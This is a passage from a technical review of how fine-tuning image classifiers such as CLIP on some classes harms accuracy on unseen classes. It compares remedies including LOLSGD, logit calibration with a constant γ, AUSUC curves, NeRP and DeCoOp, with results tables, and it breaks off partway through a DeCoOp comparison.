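| Classifier frozen | 60.4 | 34.9 | 64.34 | 43.44 |
| LOLSGD | 61.2 | 38.4 | 68.58 | 53.98 |
| LOLSGD, distillation | 60.8 | 38.8 | 70.05 | 61.85 |
| LOLSGD, rank penalty | 60.6 | 38.3 | 69.79 | 60.26 |
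| LOLSGD, distillation and rank penalty | not reported | not reported | 72.01 | 66.54 |
| LOLSGD, rank penalty, averaged predictions | 63.6 | 46.0 | 69.94 | 66.29 |
| Training on all classes | 82.1 | 82.9 | 84.13 | 84.51 |

On Office-Home, plain fine-tuning made even overall accuracy lower than the original model's. Freezing the classifier recovered 21 points of accuracy on the unseen classes, and each further remedy raised it more. The full method raised overall accuracy by 8 points and left average unseen accuracy slightly above the original model's. It beat the original model on the unseen classes for four of the six pairs of styles and was less than two points below it on the other two.

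The same remedies helped much less on VTAB. Freezing the classifier made no difference, and LOLSGD recovered fewer than 4 of the 17.5 points lost on the unseen classes. Averaging predictions helped most, but the best result, 46.0%, was 6.3 points below the original CLIP. The best method matched or exceeded the original's unseen accuracy only on Caltech101 and SUN397. It reached 37.3% on DTD and 8.4% on EuroSAT, compared with 47.0% and 20.3% for the original.

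Part of the improvement on VTAB may not require LOLSGD. The published VTAB results don't include an ordinarily fine-tuned model whose predictions are averaged with the original model's, but the Office-Home results do. There, averaging predictions raised plain fine-tuning's accuracy on unseen classes from 22.36% to 50.89%, while averaging weights, as in WiSE-FT, gave only 25.26%. With a frozen classifier and averaged predictions, ordinary SGD reached 59.19% on unseen classes and LOLSGD 63.14%, though SGD had slightly higher overall accuracy. LOLSGD therefore adds only a modest improvement once predictions are averaged with the original model's.

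The two benchmarks differ in the model, the learning rate and the number of classes, so it is unclear from the comparison which difference matters. One plausible cause is that the ResNet-50 had already learned all 65 classes from labelled pictures and only had to adjust to a new style, while CLIP had no such training on the VTAB classes. But the dataset probably matters too, because CLIPood, which fine-tunes CLIP, also beat the original model in a joint test on Office-Home.

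Combining a prompt-learning method with fine-tuning can help with the unseen classes. On CIFAR100, CoCoOp alone had an unseen accuracy of 63.08%, compared with 62.42% for the original CLIP, but raised overall accuracy only from 64.18% to 66.16%. Tu and colleagues then started from the model with CoCoOp's prompts and fine-tuned its image encoder with LOLSGD and the rank penalty, which gave 72.77% overall and 64.36% on the unseen classes. This is the only combination in their VTAB experiments that clearly improved both figures, though they tested it only on CIFAR100.

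### Camera traps and handwriting

Tu and colleagues also tested the camera-trap problem directly, using the iWildCam collection of wildlife pictures. They trained a ResNet-50 on 53 sites with 181 species between them and adapted it to each of 21 new sites, using only the earliest quarter of the site's training pictures. The split between seen and unseen species was therefore a natural one. The last column gives restricted accuracy on the seen species:

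| Method | All species | Seen | Unseen | Seen, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.71 | 35.74 | 26.43 | 58.40 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 35.38 | 51.08 | 1.90 | 52.72 |
| Frozen classifier with distillation | 41.59 | 50.40 | 17.90 | 54.23 |
| LOLSGD, distillation, averaged predictions | 39.96 | 44.79 | 25.66 | 58.22 |

Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on the seen species by 15 points, but it did not make the model better at telling those species apart. When the label set contained only seen species, the fine-tuned model was less accurate than the original, though the size of that drop is uncertain because results varied by about two points between runs. The 15-point gain must therefore come mostly from the model no longer predicting unseen species. A high score on seen classes in a joint test may mean that the model has adapted to the new images, or only that it has stopped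 predicting unseen classes.

The remedy with the best overall accuracy lost 8.5 points on the unseen species, while LOLSGD with distillation and averaged predictions avoided nearly all of that loss and raised overall accuracy by 4 points.

Results were better on a handwriting task, which involved recognising 62 letters and digits from ten new writers who each supplied samples of only some characters. Plain fine-tuning cut accuracy on the missing characters from 64.99% to 35.60%. LOLSGD with a frozen classifier restored it to 66.27% and raised overall accuracy from 84.67% to 87.47%.

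Training on more images per class did not prevent the loss of accuracy on unseen classes. In one pair of Office-Home styles, plain fine-tuning for the same number of steps gave 19.74% accuracy on unseen classes with a tenth of the images and 9.06% with all of them. Tu and colleagues suggest that fitting more images requires larger changes to the weights. The full method scored between 51% and 52% in both cases, about the same as the original model.

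### When CLIP does not know the classes

The remedies can only preserve knowledge that the pretrained model has. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, each labelled with a single digit, and the original ViT-B/32 classified 8.8% of them correctly, which is worse than guessing among ten digits. Tu and colleagues tested whether CLIP recognized digits by adding three more names to the label set. CLIP classified only 39.4% of the pictures as digits and the rest as "number plate" (32.7%), "house number" (16.8%) or "wallpaper" (11.1%).

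They conclude that CLIP represents these pictures differently from how the task defines them, so no method for preserving old knowledge could help. However, "house number" correctly describes an SVHN picture, so the test shows only that CLIP tends to name the whole object. The worse-than-chance accuracy is better evidence that it cannot recognise the digit. Model size also matters. PAINT's larger CLIP model scored 72.8% on five of the ten SVHN digits before any fine-tuning, though it had only those five to choose from. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP read whole house numbers correctly 51% of the time, and attributed the errors to repeated characters and blurry, low-resolution pictures. Mai and colleagues left SVHN out of their replication because CLIP has trouble with it.

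Tu and colleagues suspect the same mismatch on DTD and EuroSAT, since textures and land use are not objects. This would explain why CLIP starts at 20.3% on EuroSAT's unseen classes. It would not explain why fine-tuning lowered DTD's unseen accuracy from 47.0% to 15.8%, since CLIP could already classify many of those textures before fine-tuning.

*Losing the name before the box* (2026) also links the damage to prior knowledge, but in object detectors, which locate objects in a picture as well as naming them. It took detectors fine-tuned on a narrow set of categories and tested them on 752 others. In all six comparisons, each with five runs, the loss was confined to the 61 categories that pretraining had covered. Holistic Transfer also has a counterpart in detection, which Tu and colleagues had left for future work. In *ABRA* (2026), there are labelled night-time pictures of common objects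 such as cars but none of rarer ones such as motorcycles. The method tries to carry over what the detector learned about motorcycles from daytime pictures.

### Harm to similar tasks

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR100, Flowers102 or DTD, then tested it on other datasets, using each one's own class names. They ranked those datasets by similarity to the training task and found that plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy more on the more similar ones. Their own method made these drops smaller.

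PAINT's results are mostly the opposite, perhaps in part because it averages weights. The kind of similarity may also matter. PAINT's large gain on MNIST came from training on SVHN, which has the same classes. Its only drop in accuracy was on RESISC45 after training on EuroSAT. The two datasets have similar-looking images but mostly different class names, so a model that has learned to favour EuroSAT's names could easily misclassify RESISC45 images.

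These tests use text embeddings as the classifier, so they cannot distinguish an image encoder that has lost information from one that is only out of alignment with the text encoder. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, distinguished these cases by training a new linear classifier on the fine-tuned encoder's embeddings for each dataset other than the one used for fine-tuning. If the classes are still separable, the new classifier will separate them even when the image embeddings no longer match the text embeddings.

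Ordinary fine-tuning of the same ViT-B/32 model lowered this measure on other datasets by an average of 11.1 points after training on SVHN, 5.7 after EuroSAT and 1.0 after CIFAR100. Fine-tuning therefore lost some information, but most of these drops are much smaller than those in zero-shot tests. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) used a similar design with text embeddings. It fine-tuned CLIP on EuroSAT and tested it on eleven other datasets, and most of the fine-tuning methods it compared did worse than the original CLIP.

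Mukhoti and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy on other datasets by penalising changes in the image encoder's internal features at several layers. After training on EuroSAT, average accuracy on other datasets rose by 1.3 points instead of falling by 5.7, and accuracy on EuroSAT itself hardly changed. The penalty used only the fine-tuning images, whereas ZSCL requires a varied collection of reference photographs. They also found that larger models lost less. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the average loss on five other datasets was 3.0 points for ViT-B/32 and 2.3 for ViT-L/14. The VTAB results for Holistic Transfer all come from ViT-B/32, so they may overstate the loss for larger CLIP models.

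### Toxic fungi with harmless look-alikes

Average accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but some matter much more than others. Tu and colleagues built a deliberately extreme example from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and fungi. They chose six pairs of similar-looking fungus species, each with one toxic and one harmless species, and fine-tuned CLIP on 30 pictures of the harmless species only. They then tested it on 60 pictures of all twelve species and counted a false negative whenever the model labeled a toxic fungus as any harmless species.

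| Model | Accuracy on harmless species | Toxic species labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.3% | 96.7% |
| Tu and colleagues' method | 60.0% | 83.3% |

Fine-tuning nearly tripled accuracy on the harmless species but made the model label almost every toxic fungus as harmless, an error that testing only on the harmless species would miss. The original CLIP was not safe to rely on either, since a model choosing at random among the twelve names would make this mistake half the time.

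The percentages correspond to 14, 29 and 25 of 30 toxic specimens. The increase from 14 to 29 is too large to be due to chance, even with so few pictures, but it comes from six pairs that Tu and colleagues picked for their resemblance. The difference between 29 and 25 could be due to chance, so the test gives little reason to think their method makes such a classifier safer.

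## Logit calibration: is knowledge of the unseen classes lost or hidden?

In *Holistic Transfer*, Tu and colleagues treated the drop in VTAB accuracy on unseen classes as forgetting, and most of their remedies protect old knowledge during training. A year later, a team of eleven led by Mai, nine of whom had worked on *Holistic Transfer*, argued that most of the knowledge survives fine-tuning. In their account, the logits of the seen classes end up so high that the model rarely predicts an unseen class. If so, adding one constant to the logits of all unseen classes after training can recover much of the lost accuracy.

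### Two decisions inside one prediction

The probability that CLIP gives to an unseen class c is a product of two factors:

p(c | x) = P(U | x) × p(c | x, U)

P(U | x) is the probability that the image belongs to an unseen class. It equals the sum of exp(s) over the unseen classes divided by the same sum over all classes. The factor p(c | x, U) is the probability of class c when the label set contains only unseen classes. A model can therefore misclassify an image by choosing the wrong group (seen or unseen) or by choosing the wrong class within the right group.

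In the earlier example of the Bengal cat, the three unseen breeds had a combined probability of 31%, and Bengal had 81% of that. This gave Bengal an overall probability of 25%, compared with 69% for Abyssinian, so the model's only mistake was choosing the seen group over the unseen one.

Restricted accuracy on unseen classes, Acc(U/U), is accuracy on images from unseen classes when the model chooses only among those classes. On the eight VTAB datasets, it rose from an average of 64.6% before fine-tuning to 68.9% after, while joint accuracy on the same images, with all classes available, fell from 57.4% to 39.1%. EuroSAT is the most extreme case. The fine-tuned model recognised 1.2% of the unseen land-use images when choosing among all ten classes, but 47.5% when choosing among only the five unseen ones, compared with 32.9% for the original CLIP on the same five.

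### Testing the image embeddings alone

A fall in accuracy can come from the image encoder or from the class vectors in the last layer. Mai and colleagues separated the two with a nearest-class-mean classifier, which ignores the class vectors:

1. Set aside some labelled images of every class, seen and unseen.
2. Average the image embeddings of each class.
3. Assign each test image to the class with the nearest average.

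This is only a diagnostic, because a real user has no labelled images of the unseen classes. When the choice was among unseen classes only, accuracy on VTAB rose from 83.7% with the original encoder to 87.2% with the fine-tuned one. It rose from 80.1% to 81.5% on Office-Home, and from 40.3% to 61.9% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, which contain renditions and sketches of ImageNet classes. The models for these two benchmarks were ResNet-50 networks that had already learned the classes from labelled images.

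The averages hide some losses. This table gives accuracy on the unseen classes of each VTAB dataset, before and after fine-tuning. The nearest-class-mean figures are for a choice among all classes:

| Dataset | Restricted accuracy | Nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 74.9 → 85.2 | 84.2 → 88.3 |
| CIFAR100 | 72.2 → 78.8 | 66.5 → 74.1 |
| DTD | 53.9 → 50.7 | 65.0 → 65.5 |
| EuroSAT | 32.9 → 47.5 | 77.9 → 87.5 |
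| Flowers102 | 74.1 → 71.4 | 92.1 → 88.5 |
| Pets | 94.4 → 93.9 | 77.8 → 88.3 |
| Resisc45 | 58.8 → 66.2 | 81.7 → 81.3 |
| SUN397 | 55.5 → 57.3 | 72.0 → 70.8 |

Restricted and joint accuracy both fell on Flowers102, which had the fewest training images. Even there, restricted accuracy fell by less than three points and joint accuracy by 19, so most of the drop in joint accuracy came from choosing the wrong group of classes.

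Mukhoti and colleagues found that fine-tuned embeddings lose information, but they tested on other datasets. Mai and colleagues tested on unseen classes from the same dataset, whose images share a style with the training images. The two findings are compatible because training on satellite pictures can improve the embeddings of other satellite pictures and still harm those of pets or cars. The claim that fine-tuning leaves features intact therefore holds only for the kind of image in the training set.

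### Why the unseen classes keep their order

As in the VTAB experiments of Tu and colleagues, the class vectors start as text embeddings and then train along with the image encoder. One step of gradient descent on an image with embedding z and correct class y changes the vector of class c by

Δw(c) = η · (1[c = y] − p(c | x)) · z

where η is the learning rate and 1[c = y] equals one for the correct class and zero for the others. An unseen class is never the correct one, so its change is always −η · p(c | x) · z. Each training image pushes all the unseen vectors away from its own embedding, and only the size of the push differs between them.

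Mai and colleagues confirmed this on ImageNet-S, where the vectors of unseen classes moved in very similar directions and those of seen classes in quite different ones. They also measured how well fine-tuning preserved the pattern of similarities between class vectors, with a score of 1 meaning no change. On the ImageNet variants, the score was 0.999 for unseen classes and 0.969 for seen classes. On Office-Home, it was 0.998 for unseen classes and 0.979 for seen classes. During training on ImageNet-S, the logit of the correct unseen class and the highest logit among the other unseen classes fell together, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

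The vectors of seen classes also grew longer, which raises their logits. When Mai and colleagues scaled all vectors to the same length, unseen accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home, but only from 3.5% to 3.8% on the ImageNet variants. The angles between images and class vectors must therefore also contribute to the low unseen accuracy.

None of this explains why the embeddings of unseen images should improve. For that, Mai and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which a matrix U turns an input x into an embedding z = Ux. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of training image xᵢ. One step on a batch of N training images changes the matrix to

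U − (η/N) Σ gᵢ xᵢᵀ

Multiplying the new matrix by an image x of an unseen class gives its new embedding:

z_new = z − (η/N) Σ gᵢ (xᵢᵀx)

The product xᵢᵀx is large when the training image xᵢ resembles x, so the embedding of an unseen image moves in the same direction as those of similar training images. If a new camera makes all cats look darker and training corrects for this on Abyssinians, most of the correction will also apply to Bengals.

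The same formula also explains part of the bias. For cross-entropy, −gᵢ is the vector of the correct class minus the probability-weighted average of all class vectors, so each step moves a training image's features towards its own class vector. Training on an Abyssinian image therefore moves the features of a Bengal image towards the Abyssinian vector, in addition to its other effects.

The derivation covers one step in a linear network, and it shows an improvement only if the new setting changes similar classes in similar ways. Mai and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network that learned four classes and was then fine-tuned on two. The embeddings of each of the other two classes moved with those of the nearest seen class. But in the toy data, each unseen class shifts in the same direction as a seen class by design, so the example doesn't test whether real images behave this way.

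### One constant for all unseen classes

If the ranking within the unseen group is sound and only its level is too low, the remedy is to raise the whole group. The calibrated classifier chooses the class with the highest value of

s(c) + γ · 1[c ∈ U]

The classifier adds a constant γ, called the calibration factor, to the logit of every unseen class. Chao and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 by subtracting γ from the scores of the seen classes instead, which gives the same predictions.

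For the picture of the Bengal cat, the highest seen logit was 27 and Bengal's was 26, so any γ above 1 corrects the answer. With γ = 2, the probabilities change as follows:

| Class | Group | Logit | Calibrated logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal (correct) | unseen | 26.0 | 28.0 | 25% | 62% |
| Birman | unseen | 24.5 | 26.5 | 6% | 14% |
| Sphynx | unseen | 22.0 | 24.0 | under 1% | 1% |
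| Abyssinian | seen | 27.0 | 27.0 | 69% | 23% |

The same constant can also make correct answers wrong. Suppose a picture of an Abyssinian gets a logit of 28 for Abyssinian and 25 for Bengal. The prediction stays correct with γ = 2 but changes to Bengal with γ = 4. Increasing γ can't lower accuracy on unseen classes or raise it on seen ones.

Adding γ multiplies the odds that an image belongs to the unseen group by e^γ. Chao and colleagues therefore interpret γ as reflecting the prior probability of unseen classes. The right value depends on both the model and the application. A camera-trap owner who expects mostly species seen in fine-tuning needs a smaller γ than one who expects many new species.

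Changing γ does not reorder the classes within each group, so it cannot raise unseen accuracy above Acc(U/U). If the model scores Birman above Bengal for a picture of a Bengal, no value of γ will correct the error.

"Calibration" also commonly means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the word in this sense and reports that prompt tuning leaves CLIP underconfident on seen classes and overconfident on unseen ones. Its method changes the training loss to bring confidence back into line with accuracy, whereas choosing γ aims to get more answers right in a joint test.

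*CAST* (2026) computes a class vector for each unseen class from a written description, without images. These vectors differ in scale from the trained ones, so ranking all classes together would favour the seen classes. To handle this bias, *CAST* applies separate softmaxes to the seen and unseen classes, each with its own temperature, which a user can tune on held-out seen classes.

### Choosing γ without images of unseen classes

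A user who has only images of seen classes cannot choose γ by testing values on them, because the best value on those images is always zero or lower. Mai and colleagues propose two ways around this problem.

The average logit gap relies on a regularity in the original model. For any image, the logits of wrong classes are about equally high on average in both groups. After fine-tuning, the wrong seen classes score higher than the unseen ones. The method measures that difference on the training images:

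γ = average over training images of (mean logit of the wrong seen classes − mean logit of the unseen classes)

Suppose the fine-tuned model is given a picture of a beagle. If the wrong seen breeds have a mean logit of 21 and the unseen breeds have a mean of 18, the picture contributes a gap of 3. The calculation needs no further training.

Pseudo cross-validation imitates the whole problem inside the training data:

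1. Hold back some of the training images for validation, and divide the seen classes into a pseudo-seen and a pseudo-unseen group.
2. Fine-tune the original model on the pseudo-seen group only.
3. On the held-back images, find the γ at which accuracy on the two groups is balanced.
4. Repeat with other divisions, three times in all, and use the resulting γ for the model that trained on all the seen classes.

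This method requires three extra rounds of fine-tuning. It also assumes that a model trained on a fraction of the seen classes develops about the same bias as the final model.

### How much accuracy calibration recovers

The table gives joint accuracy over all classes, followed by joint accuracy on the unseen classes. The row for the best γ shows what happens when the value comes from the test labels, which no real user has:

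| Method | VTAB | ImageNet-R and -S | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 / 57.4 | 23.6 / 23.8 | 63.8 / 65.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 62.8 / 39.1 | 43.3 / 3.5 | 53.5 / 22.4 |
| Tu and colleagues' method | 63.8 / 43.5 | 47.5 / 23.1 | 72.0 / 66.6 |
| Fine-tuning, average logit gap | 66.8 / 48.2 | 55.9 / 30.5 | 65.0 / 44.9 |
| Fine-tuning, pseudo cross-validation | 57.4 / 67.8 | 57.1 / 54.0 | 72.2 / 63.1 |
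| Fine-tuning, best γ | 69.3 / 62.8 | 60.8 / 47.6 | 72.7 / 66.9 |
| Training on all classes | 80.6 / 81.3 | 71.1 / 69.8 | 82.1 / 82.9 |

With the best γ, the fine-tuned model beat the original on unseen classes in all three benchmarks. On VTAB it also reached 75.6% on the seen classes, compared with 59.3% for the original. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because adding one number per dataset after training turned an 18-point loss on the unseen classes into a 5-point gain.

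The evidence that a user can get this benefit in practice is weaker. On VTAB, the average logit gap recovered about half of the lost unseen accuracy and lowered seen accuracy by only 1.1 points. Pseudo cross-validation overcorrected. Its unseen accuracy of 67.8% was close to the 68.9% ceiling set by restricted accuracy, so the model assigned nearly every unseen image to the unseen group. But seen accuracy fell to 47.1%, 12 points below the original model's, and overall accuracy was 0.9 points below the original model's. Some VTAB datasets have few seen classes to divide (EuroSAT has only five), which may make the imitated split between seen and unseen classes unreliable.

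On Office-Home the ranking reversed. Pseudo cross-validation came within half a point of the best overall accuracy, while the average logit gap gained only 1.2 points over the original model and left unseen accuracy 20 points lower. A user with a new dataset cannot be sure which estimate to trust, though the average logit gap did beat the original model's overall accuracy on all three benchmarks.

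The gains were largest on the ImageNet variants. The ResNet-50 had learned from photographs and recognised fewer than a quarter of the drawings and sketches, so it had the most to learn there about a new style from fine-tuning. A ViT-B/32 model pretrained on ImageNet showed the same pattern with less bias. Its joint accuracy on the unseen classes of ImageNet-R fell from 24.4% to 12.2%, while the ResNet-50's fell from 24.2% to 1.7%. The ViT-B/32's restricted accuracy rose from 24.9% to 43.2%.

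No value of γ makes a calibrated model as accurate as one trained on every class. On VTAB, the model trained on every class was 11 points more accurate overall than the best of the calibrated models, and 18.5 points more accurate on the unseen classes.

### The seen-unseen curve and its area

Accuracy at a single γ depends on both the model and how well γ was chosen. Chao and colleagues avoid this by trying every value. At a very low γ the model predicts only seen classes, so its seen accuracy equals Acc(S/S) and its unseen accuracy is zero. At a very high γ the reverse holds. Plotting the two joint accuracies against each other across all values of γ gives the seen-unseen curve. The area under this curve, AUSUC, lies between 0 and 1.

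A model that always separated seen from unseen classes would reach both ceilings at once. The area under its curve would be a rectangle with sides Acc(S/S) and Acc(U/U), so AUSUC can never exceed the product of these two restricted accuracies. A low AUSUC can result from confusion between the two groups or within them.

| Model | VTAB | ImageNet-R and -S | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.444 | 0.083 | 0.499 |
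| Tu and colleagues' method | 0.553 | 0.317 | 0.618 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.586 | 0.439 | 0.632 |

By this measure, plain fine-tuning beat both the original model and the more elaborate training of Tu and colleagues on every benchmark. It also beat the original on each of the eight VTAB datasets, with gains from 0.05 on Flowers102 to 0.33 on EuroSAT. The fine-tuned model's AUSUC on EuroSAT was 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.475 set by its restricted accuracy on the unseen classes. So with a suitable γ, the model could separate seen from unseen classes almost perfectly, even though it almost never predicted an unseen class without calibration. The remaining errors were confusions among the five unseen classes.

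Gains on the seen classes raise AUSUC too, so a higher value does not prove that a model recognises unseen classes better. On DTD, AUSUC rose from 0.26 to 0.35 even though restricted accuracy on the unseen textures fell by three points. AUSUC also weights every trade-off equally, including those at either end of the curve that no user would choose.

### Conditions under which the diagnosis holds

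The diagnosis does not hold for camera traps, the most realistic of the benchmarks that Tu and colleagues built. In tests by Mai and colleagues, fine-tuning on a new site's early pictures lowered AUSUC from 0.156 to 0.130 and restricted accuracy on the unseen species from 33.9% to 27.3%. No γ can repair the drop in restricted accuracy. Nearest-class-mean accuracy on the unseen species hardly changed (32.0% before, 31.8% after), so the embeddings seem to have kept their information but become misaligned with the class vectors. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the time gap between training and test pictures, since seasons change how the same species look in the same place.

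The optimiser also matters. Mai and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Office-Home with six optimisers, four learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. With SGD, AUSUC stayed above the original model's at every setting. Adam and other adaptive optimisers, which scale the step separately for each weight, did noticeably worse unless both the learning rate and the weight decay were small. For CLIP, Hwang and colleagues found that SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 did great damage on other datasets. The VTAB results come from SGD at 0.00001, a hundredth of that rate, so they don't show that calibration would work for a CLIP model fine-tuned at a much higher rate.

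The choice of seen classes can also weaken the benefit. In the main experiments, the seen classes are a random half, so most unseen classes are closely related to a seen one. When Mai and colleagues instead fine-tuned on narrow groups from ImageNet-S, such as its 118 dog breeds or 124 kinds of device, and tested on all 1,000 classes, AUSUC still improved, but by less than with random classes. This fits the one-step derivation, in which training images of dogs have little influence on the embedding of a truck. The gains also shrank when few classes were seen, most clearly on Office-Home.

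Mai and colleagues discarded the text encoder and trained the class vectors, so the VTAB models also had a label set that was fixed before training. If a user later adds a class name, its text embedding will not have undergone the shift shared by the other unseen class vectors, so it would need its own γ rather than the one used for the other unseen classes.

Object detection shows a loss that no score adjustment can fix, because a detector must find an object before it can name it. *Losing the name before the box* fine-tuned the detector OWLv2 on a narrow vocabulary and tested it on objects outside that vocabulary. Average precision, which requires both a good box and the right name, fell from 55.64 to 7.17. The share of these objects that still got a roughly correct box fell much less, from 97.96% to 78.00%. Most of the damage was therefore to naming, as in image classification, but about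 a fifth of the objects no longer got a roughly correct box.

The paper argues that rescaling logits cannot bring those boxes back, because it does not change which candidates rank highest. Strictly, this applies only when all scores are rescaled alike. Adding a constant to the scores for unseen names could change the ranking in a detector that ranks boxes by class. But when the test required a tighter fit, about half the loss came from boxes that had moved, which no change to the scores can undo. Mixing a quarter of the pretrained weights back into the model raised the share of covered objects in every case and reduced performance on the deployment task by at most 2.47 points.

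### Whether to freeze the classifier

Tu and colleagues call it crucial to freeze the class vectors, on the evidence of the 21-point gain in unseen accuracy on Office-Home. Mai and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the same dataset. In this comparison, the last column gives nearest-class-mean accuracy on the unseen classes for Office-Home:

| Training | AUSUC, ImageNet-R and -S | AUSUC, Office-Home | Nearest class mean, Office-Home |
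|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.083 | 0.499 | 73.7 |
| All weights | 0.439 | 0.632 | 75.8 |
| Class vectors frozen | 0.356 | 0.603 | 69.5 |
| Only class vectors trained | 0.218 | 0.595 | 73.7 |

Fine-tuning with frozen class vectors made the embeddings of unseen classes on Office-Home worse. Mai and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Any change that lowers the scores of unseen classes reduces the loss. If the class vectors can move, they change in a way that lowers these scores, and γ can reverse the effect later. When they are frozen, the image encoder has to lower the scores by distorting the embeddings, which γ cannot undo.

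The two findings are compatible, because Tu and colleagues measured accuracy without calibration. Freezing the vectors limits the bias, which helps an uncalibrated model. Leaving them free produces a stronger bias but better embeddings, so accuracy is higher once γ has removed the bias. The size of the benefit depends on the estimate of γ. On Office-Home, an unfrozen model with γ estimated from the average logit gap reached 65.0% overall and 44.9% on unseen classes, practically the same as the 64.3% and 43.4% from freezing alone. With γ estimated by pseudo cross-validation, the unfrozen model reached 72.2% and 63.1%.

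The dispute is largely unsettled for CLIP. Freezing changed almost nothing in Tu and colleagues' VTAB experiments, and the AUSUC comparison covers only models pretrained on labelled images. Freezing also keeps the label set open, as in PAINT and CLIPood.

### Neutral-Reference Prompting corrects errors within the unseen group

Calibration cannot help when the model confuses two unseen classes with each other. Tian, Wei and Zhang (2026) address some of these errors in *Neutral-Reference Prompting for Vision-Language Models*, also at test time and without changing any weights. They noticed that a model often labels many images of class A as class B but rarely the reverse, which suggests a built-in preference for B. They trace such preferences to unbalanced pretraining data. Fine-tuning corrects them for seen classes, because the loss on the training images penalises the error, but not for unseen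 classes.

Their method, NeRP, measures the preference by giving the model inputs without any information about the class:

1. A language model lists, for each class, a few others that are easy to confuse with it.
2. The text encoder embeds a neutral sentence such as "a photo of an object", and the image encoder embeds the pixel-by-pixel average of all training images.
3. NeRP measures how similar each class embedding is to the two neutral embeddings. For classes i and j, the difference between their totals is the prior gap G(i, j), which is positive if the model leans towards i before seeing any evidence.
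4. When the model predicts i for a test image, NeRP switches to a confusable class j if G(i, j) is above one threshold and the lead of i over j is below another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a prior gap of 0.02 in favor of Bengal over Birman, and that the thresholds are 0.01 for this gap and 0.005 for the lead in cosine similarity. If a picture has similarities of 0.262 to Bengal and 0.260 to Birman, the prediction changes to Birman, because the prior gap is above its threshold and the lead of 0.002 is below its threshold. With a lead of 0.01, the prediction would stay Bengal.

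Tian and colleagues set the thresholds with a procedure much like pseudo cross-validation. They divide the seen classes into folds, briefly fine-tune on all but one, and choose thresholds that correct many errors on the held-out fold while making few correct predictions wrong.

They added NeRP to four finished methods, using the eleven-dataset suite and restricted accuracy:

| Method | Unseen, without NeRP | Unseen, with NeRP | Gain on EuroSAT |
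|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | 71.69 | 72.99 | 7.26 |
| PromptSRC | 76.10 | 76.87 | 4.63 |
| MMA | 76.80 | 77.59 | 2.93 |
| MMRL | 77.16 | 78.04 | 5.00 |

MMA and MMRL are newer methods that train small modules added to both encoders. The average improved for all four methods, but EuroSAT alone accounts for about half of the gain for three of them. PromptSRC gained an average of only 0.4 points on the other ten datasets.

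Seen accuracy did not change because Tian and colleagues kept the original predictions for the seen classes. They could do this because the benchmark uses separate label sets for seen and unseen classes. In a joint test, the model would first have to decide whether an image belongs to a seen or an unseen class, which is the decision that fine-tuning damages most.

The measured preference is a useful but imperfect guide. It pointed in the right direction for 79.7% of the most lopsided confusions. With MMRL and thresholds from five folds, 19.9% of the switches were mistakes, compared with 36% to 40% for thresholds from two folds. The correction adds little computation at test time, but using five folds requires five short training runs beforehand.

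## DeCoOp and OpenworldAUC: seen and unseen classes mixed in one test

The usual test for prompt learning uses separate label sets for seen and unseen classes, so the label set reveals which group each image belongs to. NeRP and DePT both rely on this information, but it isn't available for camera trap photos, for example. DeCoOp (2024) predicts whether an image's class is seen or unseen before predicting the class itself, and OpenworldAUC (2025) scores both steps with one number.

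### Choosing the group before the class

*DeCoOp* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained prompts on the usual 16 images per seen class, then tested them on images of all classes, with every class name in one label set. The model therefore had to decide whether each image belonged to a seen or an unseen class, a task called detection here.

Methods that first detect whether an image belongs to a seen or unseen class, then classify it, are older than CLIP. Chao and colleagues describe an earlier method that gave each image a novelty score and sent images with high scores to a separate classifier for unseen classes. They point out that if the score is the highest unseen logit minus the highest seen logit, this method makes the same predictions as adding a calibration factor γ to the unseen logits. Detection can therefore beat calibration only if it uses a better signal than this difference,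 or if seen and unseen classes have separate classifiers.

The simplest version in the DeCoOp paper uses a separate classifier for each group. Zero-shot CLIP compares the image with all the class names. If its top choice is a seen class, CoOp makes the prediction instead. If its top choice is an unseen class, CLIP's answer stands. (The paper calls this framework DEPT, but it has nothing to do with DePT.)

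Zhou and colleagues support the design with a theorem about average cross-entropy loss. If CLIP's loss is at most ε for choosing the group and δ for choosing the class within it, its total loss is at most ε + δ. If CoOp lowers δ by Δ on seen classes, which make up a share α of the test images, the combined model's limit is ε + δ − αΔ. A lower limit does not prove a lower loss, but the formula shows that the benefit depends on good detection and on the share of test images from seen classes.

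The full DeCoOp method replaces CLIP as the detector with trained prompts:

1. Divide the seen classes into a simulated seen group and a simulated unseen group. Do this in three ways, so that every class is in the simulated unseen group at least once.
2. For each division, train a prompt as a detector. The loss is low when the model classifies simulated seen images correctly and spreads its probabilities more evenly over the classes for simulated unseen images.
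3. Set a threshold on each detector's score with Otsu's method, which finds the cut that best separates a set of numbers into two clusters, and average the three thresholds.
4. Train a second prompt alongside each detector as a classifier. It learns from the labels of images that the detector accepts as seen, and copies zero-shot CLIP's probabilities on the rest.
5. At test time, use zero-shot CLIP if all three detectors score the image below the threshold. Otherwise use the classifier that belongs to the highest-scoring detector.

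DeCoOp can set its threshold without any images of real unseen classes because the simulated groups come from the training data. Running it on the Food101 test set takes 131.5 seconds, compared with 50.5 for CoOp and 711.7 for CoCoOp.

These are average joint accuracies over the eleven datasets with ViT-B/16:

| Method | Unseen classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 65.49 | 63.92 |
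| CoOp | 57.73 | 65.57 |
| CoOp, with CLIP choosing the group | 68.15 | 68.03 |
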